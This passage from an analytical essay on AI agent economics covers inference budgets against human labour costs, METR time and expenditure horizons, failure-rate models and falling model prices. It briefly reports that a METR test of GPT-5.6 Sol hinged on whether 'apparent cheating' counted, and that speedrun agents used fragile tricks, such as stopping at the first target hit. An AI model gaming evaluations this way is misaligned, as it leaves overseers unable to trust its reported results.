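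The human costs are similarly uncertain. METR's human times come from skilled people who are new to each project, and METR thinks these times probably overestimate how long an expert would take. If an employee who knows the project needs only a third of the time, the 3% ratio becomes 9%. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size in the human times would put the ratio anywhere between about 1% and 7%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, which makes human work look more expensive. None of the variations changed the doubling time by more than 10%, so the trend in the horizons is more reliable than their level.

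The choice of tasks is a more serious limitation. METR's tasks have clear goals, and a program can usually check the results. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and METR found that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Inference may also cost more relative to human labor when the goal is unclear, because the agent tries approaches an experienced employee would rule out immediately.

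METR's November 2026 update added tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review's coverage. If every attempt at such work fails, a low cost per attempt doesn't help an employer, and there is no completed task whose cost can be compared with a person's.

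### Newer models and longer tasks

The cost ratio at a model's horizon has become harder to calculate because the horizons themselves are uncertain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it measured a horizon of 11.3 hours if apparent cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). METR has since proposed a measure that does not need a time horizon, the "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as putting a dollar figure on how cost-effective agents are.

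The choice of model also greatly affects the comparison. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) reported in July that Sol scored one point below Claude Fable 5 on its general index at about a third of the cost. An employer who chose Fable for work that Sol could do equally well would pay roughly three times as much relative to the cost of a human worker.

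*More compute, more capability* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), provides some of the best recent evidence on longer tasks. It gives the fewest tokens that any agent needed to complete each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks. The results include models released up to December 2025 for the software tasks and up to April 2026 for the cybersecurity tasks. The tokens required rise as roughly the 0.7 to 1.0 power of the time a person needs, so doubling the length of a task increases the tokens by about 62% to 100%. At a constant price per token, an agent's cost relative to a person's therefore stays level or falls as tasks get longer, as Greenblatt expected. However, like the LessWrong estimates, these results cover only the tasks that agents completed.

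AISI's rough examples suggest a less favourable pattern. In these examples, a one-minute task uses thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. A 40-hour week is 40 times as long as an hour but uses about 1,000 times as many tokens. At $12 per million tokens, the simple average of Claude Opus 5.5's input and output prices in October 2026, a million tokens cost 10% of an hour's pay for an engineer earning $120 an hour. A billion tokens cost $12,000, or 250% of the engineer's weekly pay. Cached input would lower both bills, but the cost relative to the engineer's pay would still rise steeply with task length. The examples are hard to reconcile with AISI's fitted exponents, and AISI had not yet released its detailed analysis when it published them.

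Actual results on long tasks fall between these patterns. AISI estimates that one of its simulated cyberattacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. At the same $12 per million, 30 million tokens cost $360, or 15% of the $2,400 for 20 hours at the engineer's rate. On MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks. A billion tokens cost $12,000, the same as two and a half weeks of the engineer's time, so the model might save little or nothing without a discount for cached input.

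AISI also measured how much larger token budgets extend the horizon on its cybersecurity tasks at an 80% success rate. For frontier models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about two hours to 14. At $12 per million tokens, the maximum bill rises from $30 to $600, and the cost for each human hour rises from $15 to $43, or from about 13% to 36% of the engineer's pay. These figures probably overstate what successful runs cost because, like Ord's, they divide a maximum budget by a horizon. Still, the last part of the horizon is relatively expensive, and at the larger limit a model with three times the token price would cost slightly more than the engineer.

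The larger limit also made the trend in horizons about 60% steeper for models released over the previous year. This appears to conflict with the LessWrong finding that spending caps barely slow progress, though the different tasks may explain some of the gap. The caps also work differently. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens whether a task takes one hour or 14, so its limit cuts off more of the work as horizons lengthen. A cap of 1/32 of human cost allows 14 times as much spending on the longer task. An employer who gives agents the same budget for every job will therefore see slower progress than one whose budgets grow with the size of the job, even if both spend far less than a person would charge.

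## Which tasks justify a large inference budget

An employer who sets an agent's budget as a share of what a person would charge still has to choose the share. The right share depends on what a success is worth and how quickly the chance of success rises with spending.

### The best budget for a single task

If returns to inference are logarithmic, the chance of completing a task follows

chance of success = a + b × ln(cost),

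where ln is the natural logarithm. A gain of 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in cost makes b equal to 0.10 ÷ 2.303, or about 0.043. If success is worth V dollars and failure is worth nothing, the customer's expected profit is

V × (a + b × ln(cost)) − cost.

One more dollar of inference adds about V × b ÷ cost to the expected value of the result. Spending more is worthwhile as long as this is above $1, which gives

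best budget = b × V.

If each tenfold increase in the inference budget raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, the best budget is about 4.3% of the value of success, or $2.17 for a $50 task and $43,000 for a $1 million one. On the $50 task, each 10-point gain is worth $5. That justifies spending another $1.80 to raise the budget from 20 cents to $2, but not another $18 to raise it from $2 to $20.

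The formula does not contain *a*, the chance of success at a cost of $1, so a better model with the same slope raises the chance of success for the same money but does not justify a larger budget. Cheaper tokens have the same effect. If the price falls tenfold, the customer should still spend $2.17 on the $50 task, which now buys ten times as many tokens.

Spending too much is a worse mistake than spending too little by the same factor. On the $1 million task, a budget ten times too large reduces expected profit by about $291,000, while one ten times too small reduces it by about $61,000.

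V is often smaller than it looks, because a customer can usually hire a person instead. Suppose a missing report would cost a company $5,000, but a freelancer would reliably write it for $50. An agent that succeeds saves the company only $50, so the best budget is still about $2. METR's July note also treats human labour as the outside option that determines what an agent's work is worth. Very large budgets therefore make most sense for work that is very expensive to hire people to do, or that people have failed to do.

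The rule fails when a model's chance of success plateaus. If it stops rising at $500, the $1 million task justifies a budget of about $500, because spending the other $42,500 would not raise it further. A customer should also skip the task if the chance of success at the best budget is below b, here 4.3%, because the inference would then cost more than the expected value of the result.

When failure does harm, the best inference budget is larger, but the customer also has to account for losses from the failures that still occur. If a failure costs H dollars, the difference between success and failure is V + H, so the best budget rises to b × (V + H). On a $50 task where a mistake costs $950, it rises from about $2 to $43. At that price, the agent has to succeed more than 99.3% of the time for the customer to break even. If it succeeds 90% of the time, the customer loses about $93 per task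 on average. METR notes that the last few percentage points can also be worth far more than earlier ones, which the rule does not capture.

### Repeated attempts and the cost of checking

If somebody can recognise a failure before it does harm, the agent can try again. Another attempt is worth making while

chance of success × value of success > cost of the attempt + cost of the check.

When attempts are independent, the average cost of a success is the cost of making and checking one attempt, divided by the chance that it succeeds. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure without the checking cost and compares it with the price of a human expert.

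The cost of checking affects both the total cost and how much the customer should spend on each attempt. Suppose an agent can make quick $5 attempts that succeed 20% of the time or careful $20 attempts that succeed 50% of the time. The table shows the average cost of a success when a test suite checks each attempt for 10 cents, and when an engineer checks each one for half an hour at $120 an hour.

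| Type of attempt | With the test suite | With the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| $5, succeeds 20% of the time | $25.50 | $325 |
| $20, succeeds 50% of the time | $40.20 | $160 |

Many quick attempts are the better choice when checking is cheap. If an engineer has to review the results, careful attempts cost $160 per success, half as much as quick ones. The engineer accounts for $120 of that, so a success would still cost $120 if inference were free.

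Mathematics and programming are well suited to repeated attempts because software can do much of the checking. A proof assistant can verify a formal proof at very little cost, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. METR's note cites AlphaCode, an earlier system for programming contests, which solved almost nothing on the first try but over 15% of problems with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million. Without an automatic check, the system has to choose among its own answers, and the usual ways of choosing stop helping after several hundred attempts. Erol and colleagues found that two such methods, majority voting and asking the model to revise its own answer, rarely improved results enough to justify their cost.

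They also found that the most economical model depends on the problem. With a human expert as a fallback, a problem from the AIME mathematics exam cost an average of $2.03 with OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini and $10.67 with the best of three lightweight models. On two-digit addition, where the lightweight models were reliable, the reasoning model o1 cost about 400 times as much as the cheapest of them. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the prices are old.

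Tests are also imperfect checkers. According to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Tests are still useful as a first filter. Suppose that 20% of the $5 attempts pass and half of those are good enough to keep. The agent then needs ten attempts, on average, for each good change. Running and testing them costs $51, and having the engineer review the two that pass costs $120, for a total of $171. Without the tests, the engineer would have to review all ten, and the total would be $650.

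The bigger difficulty is that attempts on the same task often aren't independent. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent, about 60% of sets would have done so. A failure is therefore evidence that the next attempt will fail too.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance per attempt of solving half of all tasks and can never solve the other half. Its first attempt at a new task has a 25% chance of success. That chance drops to 17% after one failure, 5.6% after three and 2.9% after four. If success is worth $100 and each attempt, including the check, costs $4, the customer should give up after the fourth failure, whereas a customer who kept assuming a 25% chance would never see a reason to stop.

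A reliable and cheap check justifies a higher spending limit than b × V, because the agent can stop as soon as it succeeds. The best limit becomes b × V ÷ (1 − p), where p is the chance that the agent has succeeded by the time it reaches the limit. If p is 60%, the limit on the $1 million task rises from $43,000 to about $109,000, though most runs that succeed would cost less.

### The half-life model and long tasks

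The chance of success also depends on how long the task is. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. The agent's 50% time horizon is then its half-life. An agent with a half-life of five hours would complete 50% of five-hour tasks, 25% of ten-hour tasks and 12.5% of 15-hour tasks. We would expect this if a task consists of many steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it.

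The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) tested the same kind of decline on mathematical programming problems and found that AI models came close to it, even though many of those problems depend more on one good idea than on a long series of steps.

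Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, used the model to estimate costs. If the chance of success halves with each half-life, the average number of attempts doubles, so

cost per success = hourly cost of the agent × length × 2^(length ÷ half-life).

In Stakenborg's main example, the half-life is five hours, the agent costs $17.60 for each hour of human work, and a person costs $150 an hour. The table applies the formula to these figures but leaves out the cost of review and of the agent rereading the growing record.

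| Task length | Half-lives | Attempts per success | Agent's cost per success | Human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 1 | 2 | $176 | $750 |
| 10 hours | 2 | 4 | $704 | $1,500 |
| 15 hours | 3 | 8 | $2,112 | $2,250 |
| 25 hours | 5 | 32 | $14,080 | $3,750 |

As task length grows from one half-life to five, the human cost rises fivefold and the agent's cost rises 80-fold. The agent is cheaper for tasks of up to about 15 hours. Making inference ten times cheaper would raise this limit to about 32 hours, and doubling the half-life would raise it almost as much. Stakenborg concludes that reliability matters much more than price. The starting price still makes a large difference. The LessWrong analysis found that successful runs cost 3% of what a person would. If every attempt cost 3%, the agent would stay cheaper up to about five half-lives.

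An employer can avoid much of the exponential growth in cost by splitting the task. If the 25-hour task is divided into five parts and somebody checks each part before the next begins, each part costs $176 and the whole task costs $880 instead of $14,080. This would take ten checks on average, adding $750 if each needs half an hour of human time, and the total would still be less than half of the human cost. Stakenborg's own estimate is less favourable because it includes the cost of every handover and of reviewing finished work. In that estimate, splitting a 24-hour task into four to eight parts lowers the agent's cost from 4.3 times the human cost to between one and two times. Some work, such as strategic planning, may not divide cleanly. On the other hand, the formula assigns no value to failed attempts, even though a person can often finish a job that an agent has left 70% complete.

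The assumption of a constant failure rate has not held up well. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, which one can write as

chance of success = 0.5^((length ÷ half-life)^κ).

When κ is 1, this is Ord's model, which has a constant failure rate, but when κ is lower, the rate appears to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the constant rate was probably wrong, because κ was below 1 for every model.

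This makes long tasks much cheaper. With κ at 0.6, an agent completes 16% of tasks five half-lives long, compared with 3% under a constant rate. It needs about six attempts instead of 32, so the 25-hour task costs about $2,700 instead of $14,080, less than the person's $3,750. The agent does worse on short tasks than Ord's first model predicts, succeeding 84% of the time instead of 93% on a task a tenth of a half-life long.

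Hamilton warned that the data were too thin to settle which curve was better. Hamilton's curve fitted better for seven models and METR's for seven others. The two curves nearly agree on tasks of medium difficulty, but Ord notes that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long on Hamilton's curve as on METR's. Nobody can yet say with confidence how short a task has to be for an agent to complete it 99% of the time, which matters most when a failure does harm.

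Zhao raises the more basic objection that a curve of success against task length cannot show whether the failure rate falls within a task. The same curve appears if every task has its own constant failure rate and some tasks are harder than others, because the successes among long tasks then come mostly from the easy ones. The failure rate could even rise within each task without changing the curve.

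The two explanations have very different consequences for a customer. If each attempt at a 25-hour task has a 16% chance of success, the customer can expect to succeed after about six attempts. If the agent always completes 16% of such tasks and never completes the rest, retrying won't help with the other 84%, however large the budget. The high agreement between repeated runs suggests that differences between tasks explain at least part of the curve.

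Zhao also found that models make more errors on the same steps when those steps are part of a longer task. In one experiment, the open model Qwen3-8B carried out a chain of simple calculations. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, and in 573 of 800 when it had 48. A second model showed a larger gap. Both models are small and the task is artificial, and for Qwen3-8B much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. If commercial agents behave similarly, splitting a task also makes each step more reliable, an advantage that the half-life formula leaves out.

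### METR's expenditure horizon

Many valuable tasks have no single point of success. An engineer who makes a program faster, for example, can always try to make it faster still. For such tasks, METR proposed the expenditure horizon in July 2026, defined as the amount of money with which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. On most tasks today, METR sees the agent achieve more below this budget and the person achieve more above it.

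METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Since May 2024, contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 successive records.

To estimate what people's progress costs, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors. They reported about 142 hours of work on six records, which together made training 9.8% faster. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind each record and corrected its answers upwards to match the interviews. Together the estimates gave a figure of about 16 hours for each 1% improvement. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

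METR then had six models start from record 78, set in March 2026 with a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each run could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including compute for experiments. METR then retested the claimed improvements, because random variation in training times can make a useless change look like progress.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest and made training about 1.5% faster in total. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and a total gain of about 1%. At METR's estimate of human costs, $10,000 of human work would have produced a gain of about 4%.

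The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the two best models' ideas were good enough to include, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rest were fragile tricks, such as stopping as soon as the model first reached the target. The maintainer particularly liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the software that loads the training data and described most of the remaining changes as "fiddling with knobs".

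The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. If a 1% gain costs $1,000 of human work, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120 and GPT-5.5's to $160. If it costs $10,000, Opus 4.8's rises to $14,400 and GPT-5.5's to $9,400. The comparison is also somewhat biased against the agents, because METR counted their computing costs but not the contributors', and some of the improvements already in record 78 came from AI.

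Inference was a minor expense, while experiments made up about 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR gave the agents constant access to 32 GPUs and they used them wastefully. METR doubts that a more efficient setup would change the horizons much, since the agents' gains had largely levelled off. Even free tokens would therefore remove only a small part of the cost of this kind of research, and the agents would still run short of good ideas.

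METR suggests that an employer switch from an agent to a person when another dollar would bring the same improvement from either. The employer should therefore stop spending on the agent before the expenditure horizon, because the last dollars before the horizon buy less improvement from the agent than from a person. With logarithmic returns, the b × V rule again gives the switching point. If an agent gains 0.5% for each tenfold increase in spending, and a person charges $2,500 for each 1% improvement, the employer should switch after spending about $540 on the agent.

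These results cover agents working alone, and they are already dated. The Decoder pointed out that METR had not tested Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested 18 models, including all three, on a related contest that counts training steps instead of time. GPT-5.5 closed 8% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, Opus 4.8 39%, Opus 5 54% and Fable 5 82%. Prime Intellect did not compare the agents' cost with that of human labour, and the agents started well behind the record, where known methods could still bring large gains. None produced a fundamentally new method. Still, Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 suggests that the newer models would have noticeably longer expenditure horizons.

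### Answers that many people can use

The value of a success, V, also depends on how many people can use the result, since someone has to pay for a proof, design or program only once. If a million people each gain $5 from one answer, V is $5 million. If each tenfold increase in the budget raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, the best budget is then about $217,000.

A result from July 2026 shows what such spending can buy. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of the keys in HAWK, a digital signature scheme used to prove that a message or website is authentic. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert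 review. A team that included researchers from Leiden University and the Dutch institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica designed it to withstand quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

That is almost $1,700 an hour, more than ten times the researcher's wage in METR's study. The rate would be absurd for a routine task, but nobody has to pay for this discovery again, and everyone who might have relied on HAWK benefits from learning about the weakness before the scheme came into use. If each tenfold increase in spending adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, a $100,000 budget is right for a result worth about $2.3 million. A flaw in a signature standard used around the world could easily cost more than that.

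The HAWK attack was also easy to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, describes working code that runs in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK that its designers provided as a challenge. For about the same inference cost, Mythos improved an attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used encryption method. Nobody can run that attack in practice, so researchers had to check the reasoning. The model took a week to find the attack, and two researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

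The $100,000 is the cost of a project that succeeded. A customer who funds such projects also pays for those that find nothing, and Anthropic does not say how many of those there were. If one project in ten succeeded, each result would cost $1 million. The organisation that pays may also receive only a small part of the benefit. Anthropic gained publicity and experience from the HAWK result, while most of the added security goes to other people. A company normally bases its budget on the value it can capture, so it may spend too little on answers that are useful to everyone unless a government or charity contributes.

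Customer support is the opposite case, because each customer has a different account, order or complaint, and the company needs a new answer for nearly every query. If a person would resolve a query for $5, the best inference budget is about 22 cents. A company with a million queries a year would spend about $217,000 in total, the same as the best budget for the single answer worth $5 million, but would have to divide it among a million answers. The single answer therefore gets a million times as much inference as each query does. If the logarithmic formula held over such a range, the extra inference would add 60 percentage points to its chance of success.

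Some repetitive work lies in between, because a model can write a program that does the job from then on. Suppose a company pays 2 cents for the inference to sort each invoice. If an agent can write and test an ordinary sorting program for $500, and that program costs almost nothing to run, it pays for itself after 25,000 invoices. The company may still need the model for invoices the program cannot handle.

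## How quickly the cost of a given capability falls

When a new model needs very long reasoning to do a job, a customer can pay the full price or wait for a later model to do it for less. In a reply to Ord that Epoch AI published in February 2026, Denain accepts that new capabilities can be expensive at release but doubts that they stay expensive. Denain estimates, very roughly, that the cost of a given capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Suppose rebuilding the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it. At the faster rate, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

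Ord also expects prices to fall, so the disagreement is about how fast and for how long. Published estimates of the annual decline range from 40% to 900-fold, largely because they measure different things.

### Why later models do the same work for less

Much of the saving comes from smaller models that match older, larger ones. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 43.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021. By September 2024, Meta's Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, scored 64% and cost 8 cents per million tokens. These prices are from Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Cottier, Snodin and colleagues, 2025). Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less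 behind the frontier.

Later models also need fewer tokens. Denain gives the example of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini at its high reasoning setting used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems. In December, GPT-5.2 at its low setting needed about 5 million to do the same. GPT-5.2's tokens cost around three times as much, so the total cost fell to about a third, equivalent to a fivefold fall over a year.

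Developers have trained some models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Models are also getting better at solving problems in a single pass through the network, without writing out any steps. These two savings can conflict, because better single-pass reasoning may require a larger model, which costs more per token.

Better software reduces the cost of running a given model. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than generating them one at a time. Other methods shrink the working memory each conversation uses, so one chip can serve more users. Others let the model process only part of a long text at each step.

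Chips are also improving, and their ability to run agents is improving faster than their arithmetic speed, because running an agent also depends heavily on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing could therefore support about three-quarters more agent work than a year earlier. These figures describe capacity, so they don't show how much the price of that work fell.

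Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes of falling prices. Anyone can run an open-weight model (one whose parameters the developer has published), so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. They divided the yearly fall in open-weight prices by the fall in hardware prices and attributed the remaining threefold reduction to better models and software. Hardware and shrinking profit margins each contributed less. The split matters for forecasts because companies can keep improving their models for many years, while price cuts that come from profit margins must stop once the margins are gone.

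### Distillation turns inference into a training cost

In distillation, an expensive teacher model works through many problems at length, and the developer trains a cheaper student model to imitate its reasoning. The teacher's inference becomes part of the one-time cost of making the student, so the break-even calculation is the same as for any extra training:

break-even number of tasks = (cost of the teacher's examples + cost of training the student) ÷ saving per task.

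Suppose a teacher model solves a type of problem for $2 each, and a developer collects 50,000 solutions for $100,000. Training a student model on them costs another $20,000, and the student then solves such problems equally well for 10 cents each. The developer saves $1.90 per problem and recovers the $120,000 after about 63,000 problems.

Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Distillation*, calculated the break-even point for a real system. The teacher model was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the student model was GPT-4.1-mini. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks described in text, the teacher completed 500 tasks at 5.9 cents each, or $29.50 in total. When the student starts a new task, the system looks up similar situations in the teacher's records and adds them to the prompt. At each step the student proposes an action three times. If all three proposals agree, the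 system carries out the action. Otherwise it asks the teacher.

This lowered the cost to 2.4 cents a task. Saving 3.5 cents a task recovers the $29.50 after 843 tasks, and over a million tasks the system would save almost $35,000. The combined system succeeded on 96% of tasks, compared with 89% for the teacher and 18% for the student without examples.

The researchers kept the one-time cost unusually low by not retraining the student. In exchange, each use still involves paying for the teacher to handle the steps on which the student is unsure, and for the student to read the examples. Ordinary distillation costs more at the start and takes more tasks to recover that cost, but each use can be cheaper.

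Results were weaker on AppWorld, a harder benchmark in which agents write code to operate apps such as email and calendars. The system cost 3.5 times less than the teacher but was only 79% as accurate. That still makes each success about 2.8 times cheaper if failures are harmless and easy to spot, but otherwise the extra failures may cost more than the system saves.

Smaller models and shorter reasoning also replace a recurring cost with a one-time cost, because developers must train each new model before anyone saves on inference. Much of the fall in prices is therefore the kind of amortisation Ord describes in his account of training. But distillation cannot begin until an expensive model has the capability, so the first users still pay the full price. Developers also have the most reason to make a capability cheap when they expect many people to use it, so prices may fall more slowly for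 rare, specialised work than for the popular skills that benchmarks test.

### Following the cheapest model

One way to measure how quickly the cost of a capability falls is to pick a test score and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. The recorded price drops whenever a cheaper model that reaches the score goes on sale, and the prices of all other models make no difference.

Cottier and colleagues did this for six benchmarks. The table shows the cheapest models that matched the original GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond.

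| Date | Cheapest model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The price fell about 310-fold in 21 months, and nearly all of the fall came before June 2024. Cottier and colleagues fitted a trend line to these prices and reported a 40-fold fall per year, while comparing only the first and last prices gives 27-fold per year. The required score was low, since guessing among the four possible answers to each question would score about 25%.

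Across all the benchmarks and scores, prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond fell fastest. The lowest price for that score went from $7.50 in May 2024 to 12 cents in December, and the fitted line fell about 53-fold. Over a full year, that pace would give a fall of about 900-fold, but the data cover only seven months and four models. At the slow end, the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU went from $2.00 to 7 cents over 19 months.

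Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost fell more slowly, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They give three reasons for the difference. They priced whole benchmark runs instead of tokens, so their figures include the cost of longer reasoning. They started in April 2024, which leaves out the first year or so of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. They also had almost ten times as many models for each benchmark.

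The rate of decline varies widely around the average. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching the top band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. Including models that were poor value for money reduced the overall rate of decline by almost half.

The 13-fold estimate by Roodman and Luke Emberson is also a cost per question, but it allows more ways to save. For each score, they looked for the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget. Across five benchmarks since 2023, the cost fell 47% a quarter, which leaves about 8% of the original cost after a year, a nearly 13-fold fall. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games such as chess puzzles.

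Individual cases can be far from the average. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series scored 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. FrontierMath costs, by contrast, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026).

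Costs have also fallen on tests that involve more practical work. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* used the Artificial Analysis index, about a third of which is based on how well agents perform multi-step tasks. A level of capability that cost $1.22 a task in February 2026 cost 2.2 cents in August. CatalystNeuro wanted a model to read around 10,000 scientific papers to find which had reused datasets from a public archive. This would have cost several thousand dollars in March with one of the best models, but by August it cost a little over $100 at the same level of capability.

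### Quality-adjusted price indices

Tracking the cheapest model shows the best deal available. Economists measuring inflation instead look at how prices have changed across a whole market, and they have to account for improvements in the products. If this year's laptop costs as much as last year's but is twice as fast, the price of computing has fallen.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) compared two ways of measuring price changes for AI models between January 2025 and July 2026. A matched-model index, which tracks the price of each model from month to month, fell only 7% a year because developers rarely cut the price of an existing model. They usually release a new model that offers more capability at a similar price, and the index does not count that as a price cut.

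A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate what buyers pay for quality. Zhu combined scores from 64 benchmarks into one capability number for each model, then fitted

log(price per token) = constant + β × capability + month effect.

β measures how much more a more capable model costs. The month effects show how the price of a model with unchanged capability would have moved. Average list prices rose about 7% a year over the period, but the models on sale also improved, and at the going rate for capability, a year's improvement was worth a price rise of about 79%. Dividing 1.07 by 1.79 gives 0.60, so the price per token fell about 40% a year after adjusting for quality. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

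Half of the index's fall came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. Yet CatalystNeuro found that the cost of one level of capability fell 56-fold in roughly the same months.

The two results can both be right, because the index gives every listing equal weight, including old models that cost far more than new ones with the same capability. Suppose a market has one model at $10, and a second model with the same capability is released at $1 while the first stays on sale at its old price. The lowest price has fallen by 90%. The hedonic index averages the two prices on a logarithmic scale, which gives $3.16, a fall of 68%. With 50 old listings at $10 and one new one at $1, the index would fall by less than 5%.

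Zhu could test the effect of popularity only on the 56 models for which OpenRouter had published usage in 2025. Among these, the quality-adjusted price fell about 7-fold a year when models were weighted equally and about 22-fold when they were weighted by the tokens they processed. The sample is small and the interval is wide, from about 5- to 58-fold, but the result suggests that the 40% figure greatly understates how fast prices fall for customers who switch to better deals.

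Zhu also tracked the price of the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability and found that it fell by only 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level. These levels were the middle and the upper quarter of the market in January 2025, so cheap models had probably reached them already. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar rate of decline, 1.7-fold, for the lowest scores on GPQA Diamond. Zhu's prices are also per token, so they don't include any saving from shorter reasoning.

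Zhu could not establish any quality-adjusted decline in the cost of a completed task, which matters more to a customer. This is weak evidence that costs stayed level. Artificial Analysis had measured each model's token use only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to all earlier months. The data also included just 14 of the 87 models that Roodman and Emberson found to be the cheapest at some score. Zhu concludes that the data cannot be used to test the 13-fold estimate.

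### How long a customer has to wait

If costs fall by the same factor every year, a capability becomes affordable after

waiting time in years = log(starting cost ÷ affordable cost) ÷ log(annual factor).

Denain's $50,000 job has to become 100 times cheaper to cost $500. The table gives the wait at each of the published rates.

| Estimate | What it follows | Fall per year | Wait for a 100-fold fall |
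|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues | Token price of the cheapest model at a set score | 9- to 900-fold | 2.1 to 0.7 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark run on the best-value models | 5- to 10-fold | 2.9 to 2.0 years |
| Roodman and Emberson | Cheapest way to reach a set score | 13-fold | 1.8 years |
| Zhu | Token prices of all models on sale, adjusted for capability | 40% | 9.0 years |

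These rates measure different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. The 13-fold rate suits a customer who has a well-defined job and will switch to whatever model does it most cheaply. Zhu's 40% is closer to the rate for a customer who buys from the whole range without looking for bargains. A company that stays with one model should expect something like the matched-model rate of 7% a year. At that rate, a 100-fold fall would take more than 60 years, and the developer would retire the model long before then. The estimates based on the cost of reaching a set score are the most relevant to Denain's job, and they imply a wait of about two to three years.

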